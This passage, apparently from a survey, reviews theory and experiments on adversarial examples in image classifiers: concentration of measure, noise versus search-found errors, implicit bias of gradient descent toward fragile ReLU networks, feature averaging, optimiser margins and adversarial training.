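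In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface is a small patch around a pole. It begins at a height of 0.98, about 1.27 away from any point on the equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap with the same share begins at a height of 0.10, because 99% of the surface lies within about 0.12 of the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, any set with a non-negligible share of the probability is close to almost every point.

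The theorem gives the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error for a given error rate, but a trained network's errors could be much closer. To test this, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on samples ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. They estimated each network's error rate from a million random points and its average distance to an error from 100 searches. In every case, the distance was close to the greatest possible for that error rate.

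That comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, whose error rates were too low to measure. At least one of them, the first network, fell further short of the best possible average distance. Its average of 0.18 would be the best possible for an error rate of about 3 in 100,000, but at that rate it would have made about 300 errors in 10 million draws, and it made none. With an error rate below 3 in 10 million, its errors could have been at least 0.22 away on average, so limited accuracy does not fully explain how close they were.

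The theorem implies that, for this problem, defending a classifier by greatly increasing the distance to the nearest error requires an enormous reduction in the error rate. Gilmer and colleagues also infer that a detector could not distinguish adversarial examples from errors that arise by chance, because a typical error is also close to correctly labelled points.

### Gaussian classes and random noise

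The same calculation works for classes that are not confined to a sphere. Suppose each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. A flat boundary lies midway between the two classes. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the boundary is 2.33 from the mean of each class. A typical example is about √3072, or 55, from its own class mean, but almost all of that distance runs parallel to the boundary, so the example is typically only about 2.33 from the boundary.

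This is the geometry that, as noted earlier, lets a search find errors that random noise misses. Sutton and colleagues turned it into a bound. If a flat boundary lies at a distance ε from a point, a random change drawn from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

In 3,072 dimensions, the bound is about 1 in 10 million for random changes ten times as long as necessary, and below 10⁻¹⁹¹ for those twice as long as necessary.

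One model of a whole dataset consists of two balls of radius 1 that overlap almost completely. Suppose the centres are only 0.1 apart, the points are spread evenly through each ball, and the classifier's boundary is the flat surface midway between the centres. In 3,072 dimensions, theorems about this model imply that the classifier is at least 98.9% accurate and that at least 98.9% of points are within 0.1 of an error. A change that causes an error by pushing one point 0.1 past the boundary also pushes at least 95% of the other points in that class across it.

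Their experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes also covered two other image collections. The attack calculated the gradient once, then tried changes of 256 different lengths in that direction. As on ImageNet, they followed each success with 2,000 random changes, here at several multiples of the successful length. They counted the picture if any random change altered its label. The table gives the median results for test pictures.

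| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% |
| Random changes, 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| Random changes, 5 times as long | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| Random changes, 10 times as long | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

The contrast matches the theory's prediction at twice the length but is much weaker than predicted at ten times the length. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, 2,000 random changes should have caused errors on at most about one CIFAR-10 picture in 5,000, but they caused errors on two in five.

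A likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distance, because it followed a single straight line. In one example, 4.15% of the random changes altered the label of a cat, and 0.2% altered the label of an aeroplane. If the boundaries were flat, those rates would put the nearest error at roughly a third of the distance the attack found for the cat, and half for the aeroplane. Curved boundaries could also contribute. Either way, random noise is a very inefficient way to look for the nearest error, though in networks this size it works slightly better than the bound suggests.

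Sutton and colleagues also found that a small margin helps hide errors from random tests. They replaced the balls with two half-balls whose flat faces touch, so the classes have no gap between them but do not overlap. As the number of dimensions grows, typical points get closer to the boundary at the same rate as the part of a random change that points toward it shrinks. The chance of an error therefore stays roughly constant, at about a quarter for random changes as long as the radius of the ball. If a fixed gap separates the half-balls, that chance falls exponentially with dimension, but a search can still find a change that crosses the gap. A classifier may therefore pass a noise test and still have a margin narrow enough for an attack to cross.

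### Errors in noise and errors found by search

When noise is large enough to cause some errors, the error rate gives information about how close the nearest error is. Ford and colleagues used this to connect research on random corruption with research on adversarial examples. For most pictures, the flat-boundary model predicted the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise.

An ImageNet picture of a panda shows both the success and the limits of the flat-boundary model. When Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.08 was added to each pixel value, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the original. A search for that label found one at 0.189, whereas the noisy copies were typically 31.4 away. But a search for any wrong label found an image only 0.024 away that the network labelled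 "indri", a kind of lemur. A flat-boundary estimate for one wrong label does not limit how close errors with other labels can be.

The theorem that Ford and colleagues used to compare pockets with flat boundaries also limits how far the noisy copies can typically be from an error. If the network mislabels a share μ of the copies, at least half the copies are within σz of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. With σ at 0.1, the median noisy copy can be at least 0.5 from an error only if the network mislabels no more than about 3 in 10 million copies.

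Networks are nowhere near that. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on pictures with noise of 0.15 per pixel value. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures. The theorem concerns noisy copies, but a clean picture can be farther from an error than its noisy copies are, so for clean pictures the link has been observed in measurements but not proved.

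If the two kinds of error are related, reducing one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy pictures moderately improved resistance to attack, and that training on attacked pictures improved accuracy in noise. They also examined several published defences that had only made errors harder to find with gradient searches. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing them in noise would have revealed the problem. The link did not always hold. One MNIST network trained on attacked digits resisted small changes but did no better in noise. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked pictures reduced accuracy under the most severe change of contrast from about 85% to 55%.

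Sutton and colleagues found noise less helpful. Training with even large random changes had little effect on how many CIFAR-10 pictures their attack succeeded on, and it greatly reduced accuracy. The two results may be compatible. Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error, whereas Sutton and colleagues counted a picture as vulnerable if the attack succeeded with a change of L2 length up to 5, ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A modest increase in the distance would hardly alter that count.

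### Whether nearby errors are inevitable

If every classifier on the spheres has errors near most points unless its error rate is practically zero, perhaps the same is true of images. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem of this kind for pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, which fill a cube with one dimension per pixel. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. Let U be the highest density the class reaches anywhere, relative to pictures spread evenly over the whole cube. A random picture from the class is then either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

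1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1. Setting ε to 1 then gives a probability of 99.97%, whatever the number of pixels. A change of length 1 is only as large as turning one pixel from black to white. A companion theorem covers changes to a few pixels. In 784-pixel pictures, changing 65 pixels is enough for 99% of such a class.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. Suppose each of 784 pixels is independently and evenly spread over half of its range. U is then 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 9.3. In the 2013 search, changes with an average length of only 1.8 fooled an MNIST network. Classes of natural images are far more concentrated than the evenly spread pixels in this example, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

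If a class lies on a thin surface within the cube, U is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can give the class some volume by adding a little random noise to every picture, then apply the theorem to the noisy pictures. This is valid, but with noise of up to 0.25 in either direction, U could still be as high as 2⁷⁸⁴.

The same formula also applies to L-infinity changes, but at the common limit of 8/255 it guarantees nothing, even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues show that this is close to the best possible result for the cube. They also note that a classifier could escape the theorem by answering "don't know" over most of the cube, although an attacker could then push pictures into that region.

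The theorem also counts every nearby change of label as an adversarial example, even if the altered picture really belongs to the other class. If classes filled the cube, pictures from different classes would often be almost identical, and a perfect classifier would have to change its answer between them. The gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues measured are evidence that the usual image collections are not like this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that image classes occupy too little of the space for such theorems to apply.

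Shafahi and colleagues tested whether having more pixels makes images easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the L2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier. The image's L2 norm also doubles, so resolution alone makes no fundamental difference. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which points to a fault in training.

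Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, even after training on attacked photographs. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U and so tightens the limit on every classifier. But the experiment compares particular networks, and a harder learning problem could produce the same difference. They end by calling the question of whether such errors are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the measure of distance.

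In other settings, nearby errors are common for reasons unrelated to how the data fill the space. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality on the group of rotations to prove that various convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The proof covers networks before training, so it does not show that the errors must remain afterward.

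Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled visual task with nearly unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors lay near the true boundary between the classes, but a search could find errors almost everywhere. Restricting the search to pictures that the task could produce removed 90% of these errors, and most of the rest were near the true boundary. On the spheres, the same restriction left errors close to typical points, so the spheres may be a poor model for tasks like this one.

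Gilmer and colleagues made the most direct test on real images when they asked whether their theorem could hold for MNIST. A sphere varies equally in all directions, so it makes no difference where a cap of errors is centred, but handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction of greatest variation and imagined a classifier that was wrong only about the 1% of digits at one extreme. The average distance from a test digit to this region of errors was 6.59.

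No trained network has its errors arranged that way, but the example rules out any theorem that a 1% error rate on MNIST must put errors much closer than this on average. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of only 1.3. A network trained on attacked digits had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated average distance of 5.0, though a better search might reduce that figure. On the spheres, greater distance required fewer errors, but on MNIST the network with twice the error rate had errors almost four times as far away. The geometry of the digits therefore cannot explain why the ordinary network's errors were so close.

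## Why gradient training does not give ReLU networks an input margin

If the geometry of MNIST digits does not force a network's errors to be so close to them, the training method may be partly responsible. That would be surprising, because the usual method, gradient descent, tends to enlarge a margin. It repeatedly changes every weight by a small step to lower the training loss. On separable data, this leads a linear classifier to the SVM's boundary, the one farthest from the training examples. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, credit Soudry and colleagues with first proving this in 2018.

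A similar theorem covers ReLU networks, but its margin is relative to the length of the weights. One network can have a larger margin in this sense than another even if its boundary passes closer to the examples.

### The margin that training enlarges

The tendency comes from the shape of the loss. For an example with output margin q, the exponential loss is e^(−q) and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−q)). Both shrink as q grows but never reach zero, so a network that already labels every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making its scores larger. The weights grow without limit, and the examples with the smallest output margins soon account for almost all the remaining loss. An example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much exponential loss as one with a margin of 20. Further training therefore mainly raises the smallest margins. Researchers call this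 tendency an implicit bias because it comes from the training method rather than from a penalty in the loss.

The theorem applies to networks whose scores all change by the same factor when every weight is multiplied by the same positive number. A two-layer ReLU network has this property. Its score is

N(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_h max(0, w_h·x + b_h),

and the sign of the score gives the label. Each term is one hidden neuron, with a list of input weights w_j, a bias b_j and an output weight v_j. Let θ be the list of all these numbers. Doubling θ multiplies every score by four but changes no label, so the decision boundary depends only on the direction of θ.

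Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from a result that combines work by Lyu and Li with work by Ji and Telgarsky. It concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough for the network to label every training example correctly, the direction of θ converges to that of a stationary point of the problem

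minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the hard-margin SVM problem with all the network's weights in place of w. A stationary point, or KKT point, satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be even locally optimal.

For an SVM, ‖w‖ is also the Lipschitz constant of the score, so shortening w moves the boundary away from the examples. In a two-layer network, the gradient of the score near x is the sum of v_j w_j over the active neurons, those with w_j·x + b_j > 0. Its length is at most ½‖θ‖², so an output margin of 1 guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within a distance of 2/‖θ‖². This distance is usually tiny, because the bound does not account for which neurons are active near the example.

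Vardi and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of margin disagree. It has d training inputs in d dimensions. Input i has the value √d in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else, and half the inputs are labeled positive. With d = 10,000, each input has a length of 100, and any two are about 141 apart. Two networks each have one hidden neuron per training input, and the neuron's output weight is that input's label.

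The first network has w_j = 2x_j/d and a bias of −1 in every neuron. At example i, neuron i receives an input of 1 and all the others receive −1, so only neuron i is active. A change to the example shorter than √d/2, or 50, alters each neuron's input by less than 1, so it can't switch neuron i off or any other neuron on, and the label stays the same.

The second network has w_j = x_j/d and no biases. Its output margin is also exactly 1 on every example, but the other neurons now receive an input of exactly 0, so any increase in that input activates them. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates of a positive example that belong to negative examples makes each of the 5,000 corresponding neurons lower the score by 0.0004. Together they lower it by 2, from 1 to −1. This change has length 2.8, and half of it is enough to reach the boundary.

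| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of each neuron | −1 | 0 |
| Smallest output margin | 1 | 1 |
| Squared length of the weights, ‖θ‖² | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| The same, after balancing each neuron's input and output weights | 20,004 | 200 |
| Radius guaranteed by the balanced weights | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Actual input margin | at least 50 | about 1.4 |

Balancing means multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by some number and dividing its output weight by the same number, which leaves the score unchanged. After balancing, the second network's parameter-space margin is 100 times the first's, although its input margin is less than a thirtieth as large. The first network is stable because its negative biases keep most neurons inactive near each example. But biases add to the length of θ, so a method that shortens θ tends to remove them.

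### One change that flips every training example

Vardi and colleagues cite several papers proving that, in various ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights, a small change to any fixed input can flip its label. Like the proof for random convolutional networks, these proofs do not cover trained networks.

To study trained networks, Vardi and colleagues first show that a robust network exists for a broad range of training sets. All inputs have length √d, and the inner product x_i·x_j of any two different inputs has a size of at most c × d, for some constant c below 1. The network has one neuron per example, with

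w_j = 2x_j / (d(1 − c)), b_j = −(1 + c)/(1 − c) and v_j = y_j.

With c = 0.2 and d = 10,000, each bias is −1.5. An example's own neuron receives an input of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, and every other neuron receives at most 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Each w_j has a length of 0.025, so a change of length 20 alters any neuron's input by at most 0.5. The example's own neuron stays active and the others stay inactive. The network therefore tolerates every change up to a length of 20. (On the same data, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier would tolerate changes up to about 63, half the smallest possible distance between examples.)

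Gradient flow does not find such a network. Suppose there are m training examples, with at least a fixed share in each class. Let p be the largest size of any inner product between two of them, and suppose that m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). Vardi and colleagues prove that one vector,

z = η × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_m x_m), with η > 0,

then fools every stationary point of the margin problem. Subtracting z from any positive training example, or adding it to any negative one, flips the label. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m). If the examples are almost orthogonal and m is proportional to d, this length stays bounded however large d becomes, while the robust network tolerates changes proportional to √d. The theorem holds for any number of hidden neurons and any starting weights, as long as training drives the loss to zero.

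The proof uses the fact that, at a stationary point, each neuron's weights are a combination of training examples:

w_j = v_j × (sum over i of λ_i y_i s_ij x_i).

Here λ_i is never negative, and it is zero unless example i has an output margin of exactly 1. The factor s_ij is 1 if neuron j is active at example i and 0 otherwise. The weights of a neuron that raises the score (v_j > 0) therefore add positive examples and subtract negative ones, and these signs are reversed for a neuron that lowers the score.

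Subtracting a multiple of the sum y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m from a positive example never increases the input to a neuron that raises the score, and never decreases the input to one that lowers it. This is because each training example's inner product with itself is d, which outweighs its inner products with all the others, since those add up to less than d/3. Some of the score-lowering neurons may be inactive, but the proof limits how far below zero their inputs can be. The first part of the subtraction brings all these inputs to zero or above, and the rest lowers the score from 1 to −1 or below.

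The change can be short because it combines the directions of many examples. The score-lowering neurons must respond to every negative example for the network to label them all correctly. Moving a positive example all the way to one negative example would take a change of order √d. The total response can be just as large if the positive example moves a small fraction of the way towards every negative example, and because these directions are nearly perpendicular, the combined change is shorter by a factor of order √m.

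The vector z depends on the training set but not on the network, so the same change fools every two-layer network that gradient flow could converge to. This fits the observation, first made in the 2013 experiments, that different networks share errors. It also fits later reports that a single pattern can change the labels of many images.

For random inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the condition allows only about a dozen training examples, because the largest inner product among that many is typically about 260. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version for training sets of any size. It limits only the number of examples with an output margin of exactly 1, and it guarantees errors only near those examples.

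Their experiments went well beyond the limit. They drew random inputs in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, gave them random labels and trained two-layer networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The largest training sets had about 31,600 examples in 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the examples had an output margin within 10% of the smallest. A change much shorter than √d, in one shared direction, flipped the network's predictions for all of those examples.

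These networks had 1,000 hidden neurons, fewer than the examples in the largest sets, so the construction with one neuron per example does not prove that a robust network of that size existed. A second, more convincing experiment used as many examples as dimensions and varied the width from 100 to 8,000 hidden neurons, which made almost no difference to the change needed. The wider networks were large enough for the robust solution, but training did not produce it. Because the labels were random, none of these networks could be accurate on new examples, so the experiments apply only to memorised data.

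### A network that approaches the best margin slowly

The parameter-space margin does not always conflict with the input margin. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a problem with one negative example at −1 and one positive example at 1 on a line. The network has two hidden neurons:

N(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

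The best boundary is at 0, which gives both examples an input margin of 1. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that gradient flow and gradient descent with ordinary step sizes both reach this boundary in the limit.

The approach is extremely slow. After an early phase, each neuron is active at only one of the examples. The boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, so only growth in the denominator can bring the boundary back to 0. The updates shrink in proportion to the loss, which falls exponentially as the scores rise, so the weights grow only in proportion to ln(t), where t is the number of steps. For almost all starting weights that already classify both examples well enough, the gap between the actual and the best input margin shrinks like 1/ln(t). Halving the gap requires doubling ln(t), which means squaring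 the number of steps.

Suppose w₁ starts at 2.8, w₂ at −0.25 and both biases at 0, with a step size of 0.05. The boundary then starts exactly at the centre, 0, which is the best position. The paper's update rules move it to about 0.21 within 600 steps. After a million steps it is still about 0.10 from the centre, and getting within about 0.05 would take more than 200 billion steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues consider this rate prohibitive, and it is prohibitive for reaching the exact optimum. But it is a weak explanation of adversarial examples, because the input margin in this run never drops below about 79% of the best possible value. The starting weights here are also unusually unbalanced. By the paper's formula for a standard random initialisation, only about one successful run in 25 would have a larger constant in the numerator. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that the same slow dynamics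 probably occur inside larger networks, but they prove the rate only for this one.

The result raises a difficulty for the theorem about stationary points, because training that approaches its limit this slowly may in practice stop long before reaching it. To speed up convergence, Vardi and colleagues kept increasing the step size in their experiments. It would be more useful to know what training does in a limited number of steps.

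### How averaging makes an accurate network fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem from training examples to new ones when the data come in clusters. Each example is one of k cluster centres plus Gaussian noise, and every cluster belongs to one of two classes. The centres are nearly orthogonal and have length √d, where d is the input dimension. The number of clusters replaces the number of examples in the theorem, so the training set can be far larger than d.

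They prove that every stationary point labels almost all new examples correctly, even if the network has many more weights than there are training examples. The implicit bias therefore prevents harmful overfitting. But if each class contains a fixed share of the clusters, moving almost any new example along a single direction, by at most a constant times √(d/k), changes the label the network gives it. A network with one negatively biased neuron per cluster would tolerate changes up to √d/8. When the clusters are tight, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier is also accurate and tolerates changes proportional to √d, so neither the data nor the need for accuracy forces the boundary to be so close to the examples.

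These results concern very high dimensions and many clusters. With orthogonal centres in 10,000 dimensions and noise of 0.01 per coordinate, the paper's condition allows 26 clusters. The trained network's flipping distance is then about 20 times an unspecified constant, while the robust network's guaranteed radius is 12.5, so the theorem does not prove that the trained network is more fragile than the robust one at this size.

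Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a specific description of the trained network. They scale the data so that the centres μ₁, …, μ_K have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal. If training starts from very small weights, they conjecture, every important neuron ends up pointing towards the average of all the centres in one class. The network's score is then proportional to

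max(0, sum of μ_k·x over the positive clusters) − max(0, sum of μ_k·x over the negative clusters).

At a positive centre, this formula gives a score of 1. If the input moves a distance t from there, away from every positive centre and towards every negative one by the same amount, each of the K inner products changes by t/√K. Together these changes lower the score by t√K, so it reaches zero at t = 1/√K. With 100 clusters, that distance is 0.1, although the centres are 1.41 apart.

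This also shows that a boundary can lie close to the examples without being tilted. If the two classes have 50 clusters each, every class average has a length of only about 0.14, because the 50 centres are orthogonal. The two averages are then only 0.2 apart, and a boundary midway between them, as in a nearest-centroid classifier, is 0.1 from a typical centre. The boundary is close here because averages of many different clusters are similar, not because it is tilted, as it was in the earlier SVM experiments.

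The same arithmetic explains why the two-neuron network did well. Each class has only one cluster, so there is nothing to average. K is 2 and 1/√K is 0.71, which is half the distance between the centres, so no classifier could do better.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for gradient descent with a limited number of steps. They fixed the output weights, trained the rest from very small starting values, and showed that each neuron's weights come close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres. The trained network is almost perfectly accurate on new data, but its robust accuracy is close to zero at distances on the order of √(d/k). Because this happens in finite time, slow convergence to a stationary point does not undermine the result.

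The proof requires an input dimension at least on the order of k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion dimensions, ignoring constant factors. But the same pattern appeared in an experiment with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and only 1,000 training examples, which suggests that the requirement comes from the method of proof.

### Training that keeps the clusters apart

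Li and colleagues then changed only the labels. They trained a network to predict which cluster each example came from, and afterwards combined the cluster probabilities into probabilities for the original two classes. They proved that each neuron now aligns with a single cluster centre and that the network withstands input changes proportional to √d, the largest order possible.

More detailed labels do not by themselves force the network to be robust. Li and colleagues also describe a network that labels every cluster correctly with almost no loss, but its weights mix in the other centres of the same class. It is still fragile at distances on the order of √(d/k). When the network is trained on cluster labels, the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to the robust network instead, so the same bias helps in this case.

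To test this on images, the researchers trained ResNet18, a standard deep network, from scratch on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST classes were odd and even digits, and the CIFAR-10 classes were two arbitrary groups of five categories. They also trained networks on all ten categories and combined those networks' scores into the same two classes. Under projected gradient descent attacks with increasing L2 limits, the networks trained on ten labels kept higher robust accuracy on both datasets.

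Min and Vidal kept the two labels and changed the activation. In their version, a neuron computes

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

in place of max(0, w·x). With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. With a higher p, the output falls off faster as the angle between the input and the neuron's weights widens.

The higher power affects both what the network learns and how it responds to an attack. When training starts from very small weights, each neuron's weight vector first turns towards a particular direction and only then grows. During the first phase, each centre pulls on a neuron in proportion to the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between them. With p = 1, all the centres that activate the neuron pull equally, so it turns towards their average. With p = 3, a centre at an angle of 30 degrees pulls three times as hard as one at 60 degrees, so the neuron turns towards the closer centre,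 which increases the difference in pull.

A network with one group of neurons for each centre can then be almost unaffected by many small changes. Take 100 clusters, 50 in each class, and move a positive centre by 0.3 in the direction that fools the averaging network. Its inner product with its original position falls from 1 to 0.97, and its inner product with each negative centre rises from 0 to 0.03. The averaging network's score drops to −1.5. With p = 3, the 50 negative terms contribute only 50 × 0.03³, or about 0.001, and the score is still 0.91. Separate neurons alone would not be enough, because with ordinary ReLU neurons and no biases the score would be 0.97 − 1.5, or −0.53.

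For p of at least 2, Min and Vidal prove that such a network tolerates changes up to about 0.71 if the noise is small enough. In 2024 they had only partly proved that training produces such a network. They showed that neurons move away from the class average early in training when p is at least 3 and the training set consists of the exact centres. Networks trained on noisy data with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions also ended up close to the predicted solutions for p = 1 and p = 3. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust networks with this activation on clustered data. The proof is for Gaussian clusters with orthonormal centres and does not apply to ordinary ReLU networks.

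On MNIST, networks trained to separate odd from even digits became more resistant to L-infinity attacks and slightly more accurate as p increased. These networks started from weights of ordinary size, and their neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden features stayed more varied than with ordinary ReLU. The activation also helped networks trained on all ten digits.

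### Adam and Muon

Most large networks now learn with other variants of gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon adjusts the step for a whole weight matrix so that it is equally strong in every direction it affects. Gronich and Vardi prove that both tend towards stationary points of a margin problem, but with different measures of weight size. Adam's measure is the largest absolute value of any weight, and Muon's is the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the network.

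The proofs assume that the step size shrinks over time, that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin, and that the activation is smooth, such as a squared ReLU. For ordinary ReLU, they need a further condition, which appeared not to hold in tests with two-layer networks on MNIST. Still, when Gronich and Vardi trained networks with either activation to separate odd from even digits, the choice of optimiser determined which margin became largest.

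They leave the effect on adversarial robustness as an open question. Muon's measure seems the most promising, because the product of the layers' largest singular values limits the Lipschitz constant, as in the calculation for AlexNet. But in the example with 10,000 inputs, the fragile network still has the larger margin by this measure. Its two layers have singular values of 0.01 and 100, which guarantee a radius of 1. The robust network's values are 0.02 and 100, which guarantee a radius of only 0.5, though its actual input margin is at least 50. A larger margin of Muon's kind can therefore also come with a smaller input margin, although the example does not show which network Muon would find.

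Other methods aim to speed up training. For linear classifiers, scaling each step according to the current loss makes the gap to the best margin shrink like 1/t instead of 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps could overshoot in a nonlinear network or switch off neurons permanently. Faster training would also not help where the network that training converges to is itself fragile.

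### Which assumptions carry over to photographs

The negative results require each label to cover many distinct groups of examples, with the groups pointing in nearly orthogonal directions. Training finds a robust solution when each class has only one group, when the labels identify the groups, or when the activation suppresses weak responses. Negative biases could also suppress weak responses in ordinary ReLU neurons, but they increase the norm of the weights.

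Near-orthogonality is a strong assumption for images. Pixel values are never negative, so two raw images usually have a large inner product even if they show different things. After Min and Vidal subtracted the average training image from every MNIST digit, images of different digits tended to have small or negative inner products.

A more serious problem is the direction of the predicted change. When the two classes are equally large, z is proportional to the difference between the class averages, so for photographs the change should look like a faint blend of one average image and the negative of another. But the changes that fool deep networks on photographs usually look like noise, so averaging raw pixels is unlikely to explain them.

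The averaging could instead happen among the features that a deep network computes in its hidden layers. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the final layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network. When they trained the new layers on two classes of five categories each, the weights aligned about equally with the average features of all five categories in a class. When each of the ten categories had its own label, each group of weights aligned mainly with one category. This supports the theory for the last layers of a deep network. It doesn't show that averaging also occurs in the earlier layers, because the researchers kept those fixed.

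Learning to distinguish ten categories is not enough to make a network stable. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues attacked had learned all ten and still failed on almost every altered picture. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks may combine many small, meaningful features of an object into one fragile feature, which would allow averaging within a single category. They cite earlier experiments in which labelling the parts of objects made recognition systems more robust. Those results fit the conjecture, but labels for parts also give a network more information about each picture, which could improve its robustness in other ways.

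## Adversarially trained networks and their measured stability

Ordinary training lowers the loss only at the training pictures, so it does not penalize a boundary that passes very close to one. For each training picture, adversarial training searches for the change within a fixed distance that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. Networks trained this way are far more stable than ordinary ones, but the improvement is much larger around their training pictures than around new ones.

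### Training on the worst nearby picture

Let θ stand for the network's weights and ε for the distance limit, usually in L-infinity distance. Adversarial training aims to

minimise, over θ, the average over training examples of max loss(x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all changes of length at most ε.

The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the largest loss within distance ε of a picture is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above 50% at every point in that range, so the network is both right and stable there. If training could compute this maximum exactly and bring it below ln 2 for every training picture, all of them would have a guaranteed radius of ε.

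Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that Robey and colleagues used as an attack. Each step replaces the altered picture x′ with

clip( x′ + α × sign(∇ loss(x′, y)) ),

where α is the step size and "clip" brings any pixel that has moved by more than ε back to the limit. After about ten steps, the altered picture, with its original label, serves as the training example for one update of the weights. This search takes up most of the training time. In the PRBench experiments of Zhang and colleagues, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 3 seconds with ordinary training and 30 seconds with PGD.

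Training with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, takes much less computation than training with several, but it can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with a limit of 12/255 labelled 80.23% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. The single step finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear throughout the allowed region, so a network can lower its loss at the point where the step lands and leave errors elsewhere. The paper's remedy, which builds the step from a different norm, reached 32.13% robust accuracy at the same limit and 71.12% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

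Running PGD for ten steps makes this failure less likely but does not rule it out. The loss PGD finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a low training loss under attack does not guarantee a low loss at points the search did not visit.

### The margin that adversarial training enlarges

For a linear classifier, the worst L-infinity change to an input has an exact formula, so adversarial training doesn't have to search for it. Goodfellow and colleagues showed for logistic regression that this change lowers each example's output margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) prove where gradient descent on the resulting training objective leads.

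They consider linear classifiers without a constant term, so the boundary passes through the origin. They also assume that some such boundary separates the classes even after each training example expands into a cube containing every allowed change. The direction of w then converges to the robust maximum-margin direction, the vector of length 1 that maximises the smallest value of

y_i(w·x_i) − ε‖w‖₁

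over the training examples. This is the direction a hard-margin SVM would choose if its training set consisted of the whole cubes. In the limit, no L-infinity change of up to ε can flip the label of any training example.

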